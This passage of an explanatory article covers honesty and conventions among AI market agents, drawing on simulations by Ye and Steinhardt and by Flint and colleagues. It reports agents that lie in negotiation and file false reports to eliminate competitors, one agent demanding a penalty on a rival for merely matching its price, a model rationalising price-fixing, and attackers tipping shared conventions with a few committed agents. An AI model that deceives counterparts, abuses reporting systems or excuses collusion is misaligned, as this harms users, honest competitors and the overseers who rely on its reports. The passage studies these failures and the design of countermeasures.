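The bad agents broke more rules and abused the reporting system. The retrained ones filed false reports to get rid of competitors, without being taught to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the retrained agents reported mostly truthfully, probably because removing a greedy fleet left more fish for them. Agents told to win at all costs were less selective there, and their false reports removed most of the fleets within three rounds.

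Ye and Steinhardt then tried other ways of handling reports. The scores below show how well each method removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents when the rule-breakers were the retrained agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
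| Check it, and remove the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh it by the reporter's record, then check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents sometimes made honest mistakes and so did the model that checked the reports. The last method reduces a false reporter's influence instead of removing it. An agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has a reliability of

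(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. With k at 3, an agent with four confirmed reports and four false ones falls to 6/37, or 0.16, so five such agents would have to report the same target. If confirmed and false reports counted equally, its reliability would be 0.55, and two such agents would be enough.

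Growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters worked better in most cases where the bad agents had instructions or hints to abuse the system, because those agents filed so many false reports that they were soon removed.

An unwritten convention would be harder to enforce this way, because the checking model would have no text to compare the behaviour with. Removing an agent works only if it can't return under a new name. Agents can also use a reporting system against fair competition. In the vending simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol demanded a penalty for a rival that had only matched its price.

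### Would users switch to a ruthless agent?

If honest agents earn their users less, users may abandon them. In the bicycle example, suppose that when both sides lie, half the deals fail and the two sides split the gains from the rest equally, so each earns $10 on average. The table adds this case to the earlier figures and shows what your agent earns you.

| | Other side honest | Other side lies |
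|---|---|---|
| Your agent is honest | $20 | $5 |
| Your agent lies | $35 | $10 |

A lying agent earns more whatever the other side does, but if every user switches to one, each earns $10 instead of $20. Developers could cause the same shift by training agents on results. Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which social media agents optimised for engagement learned to post misleading content.

Users might be slow to switch agents. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse prices, and the vending simulations didn't show that ruthlessness was profitable overall. But companies that make thousands of purchases can measure the difference, and the people who chose an agent for the die-roll task preferred dishonest ones.

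A shared industry standard would give everyone $20, but the gain from cheating would grow as the standard spread. Lying earns an extra $6 on average when 10% of agents are honest and an extra $14 when 90% are, so a provider outside the standard could offer users more as others joined. The standard would also have to be limited to banning false statements. If competing companies also agreed on how hard their agents may bargain, they could end up in something like the Nasdaq dealers' convention.

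To deter lying, the average penalty per lie must exceed the $15 a liar gains from an honest counterpart. If victims can prove one lie in 20, the penalty for a proven lie must exceed $300, five times the price of a $60 bicycle. But agents' negotiations leave a written record. If that record let victims prove half the lies, a penalty just over $30 would be enough.

Repeat dealing keeps agents honest if the chance of another deal, multiplied by the chance of being recognised, is at least (35 − 20)/(35 − 10), or 0.6. A person who buys one bicycle will probably never meet the seller again, but the company that provides her agent may deal with the same shop a thousand times a year. If the shop can tell whose agent lied and bargains harder with that company's other agents, the company has a strong reason to keep them all honest. Someone selling a single old bicycle wouldn't have this protection,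 and the shop's harder bargaining would also hurt the company's honest users.

Sellers may also prefer agents they can trust. A shop that could recognise honest agents would match only their quotes. An agent that invented a quote would then pay the usual $60, while an honest agent with a real quote would get the lower price without going elsewhere. Edelman and colleagues propose that agents commit to shared values before negotiating, but they list false commitments as an unsolved problem. A provider's promise to compensate anyone its agents deceive would be more convincing, because a dishonest provider would lose money by making it.

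Together these replies make a reasonable case for honest agents in business purchasing and large shops, where deals are frequent and sellers can keep records. The case is much weaker for single deals between strangers.

### Whose conventions?

In some street markets, buyers are expected to open at half the asking price, which would be rude in many shops. An agent should normally follow the conventions of the market it enters, because the people there rely on them. This rule doesn't help when the two sides come from different markets, for example if one thinks an accepted offer is binding and the other thinks nothing is settled until payment. People may find it awkward to ask at the start which convention applies, but two agents can agree on one in a single message.

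Agents that follow local conventions will also preserve bad ones. In the early 1990s, an agent looking for behaviour that individual desires don't explain would have learned to avoid quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar on Nasdaq, and angry phone calls would have confirmed the rule. An agent using virtual bargaining would have accepted the convention if it had imagined a bargain among dealers only, but not if it had included investors. The imagined bargain therefore has to include outsiders who bear the convention's cost.

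Letting agents judge conventions for themselves is also risky, because a capable model can find excuses, as Fable 5 did for price-fixing. A developer could let an agent refuse to join a convention that seems to harm outsiders, but require it to consult a person before breaking one that protects outsiders.

### How few agents can change a convention

Conventions can also form and change among the agents themselves. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which two agents at a time each choose a word. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Once the whole group has settled on one word, the researchers add committed agents that always use another.

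The share of committed agents needed to change the group's word varied widely. In a large population based on a DeepSeek model, 3% could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Committed agents could sometimes switch a group from one word to another by way of a third, even when no number of them could do so directly. But fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total share of committed agents needed. Sometimes adding a third word to the options made the change easier, even though no agent promoted that word.

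An attacker could use these weaknesses to undermine a useful convention, and a regulator could use them to end a harmful one. Either could stop too early. When the committed agents did so, the group settled on an unintended third word in 3 to 13% of cases.

The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to markets, because Flint and colleagues used small open models, every agent in a group ran on the same one, and all the words were equally good. In markets, breaking a convention of restraint is profitable, so a few committed agents would probably find it easier to end one than to restore it. This could help buyers when the convention is a price cartel, because a seller who undercuts the others gains customers until the other sellers respond.
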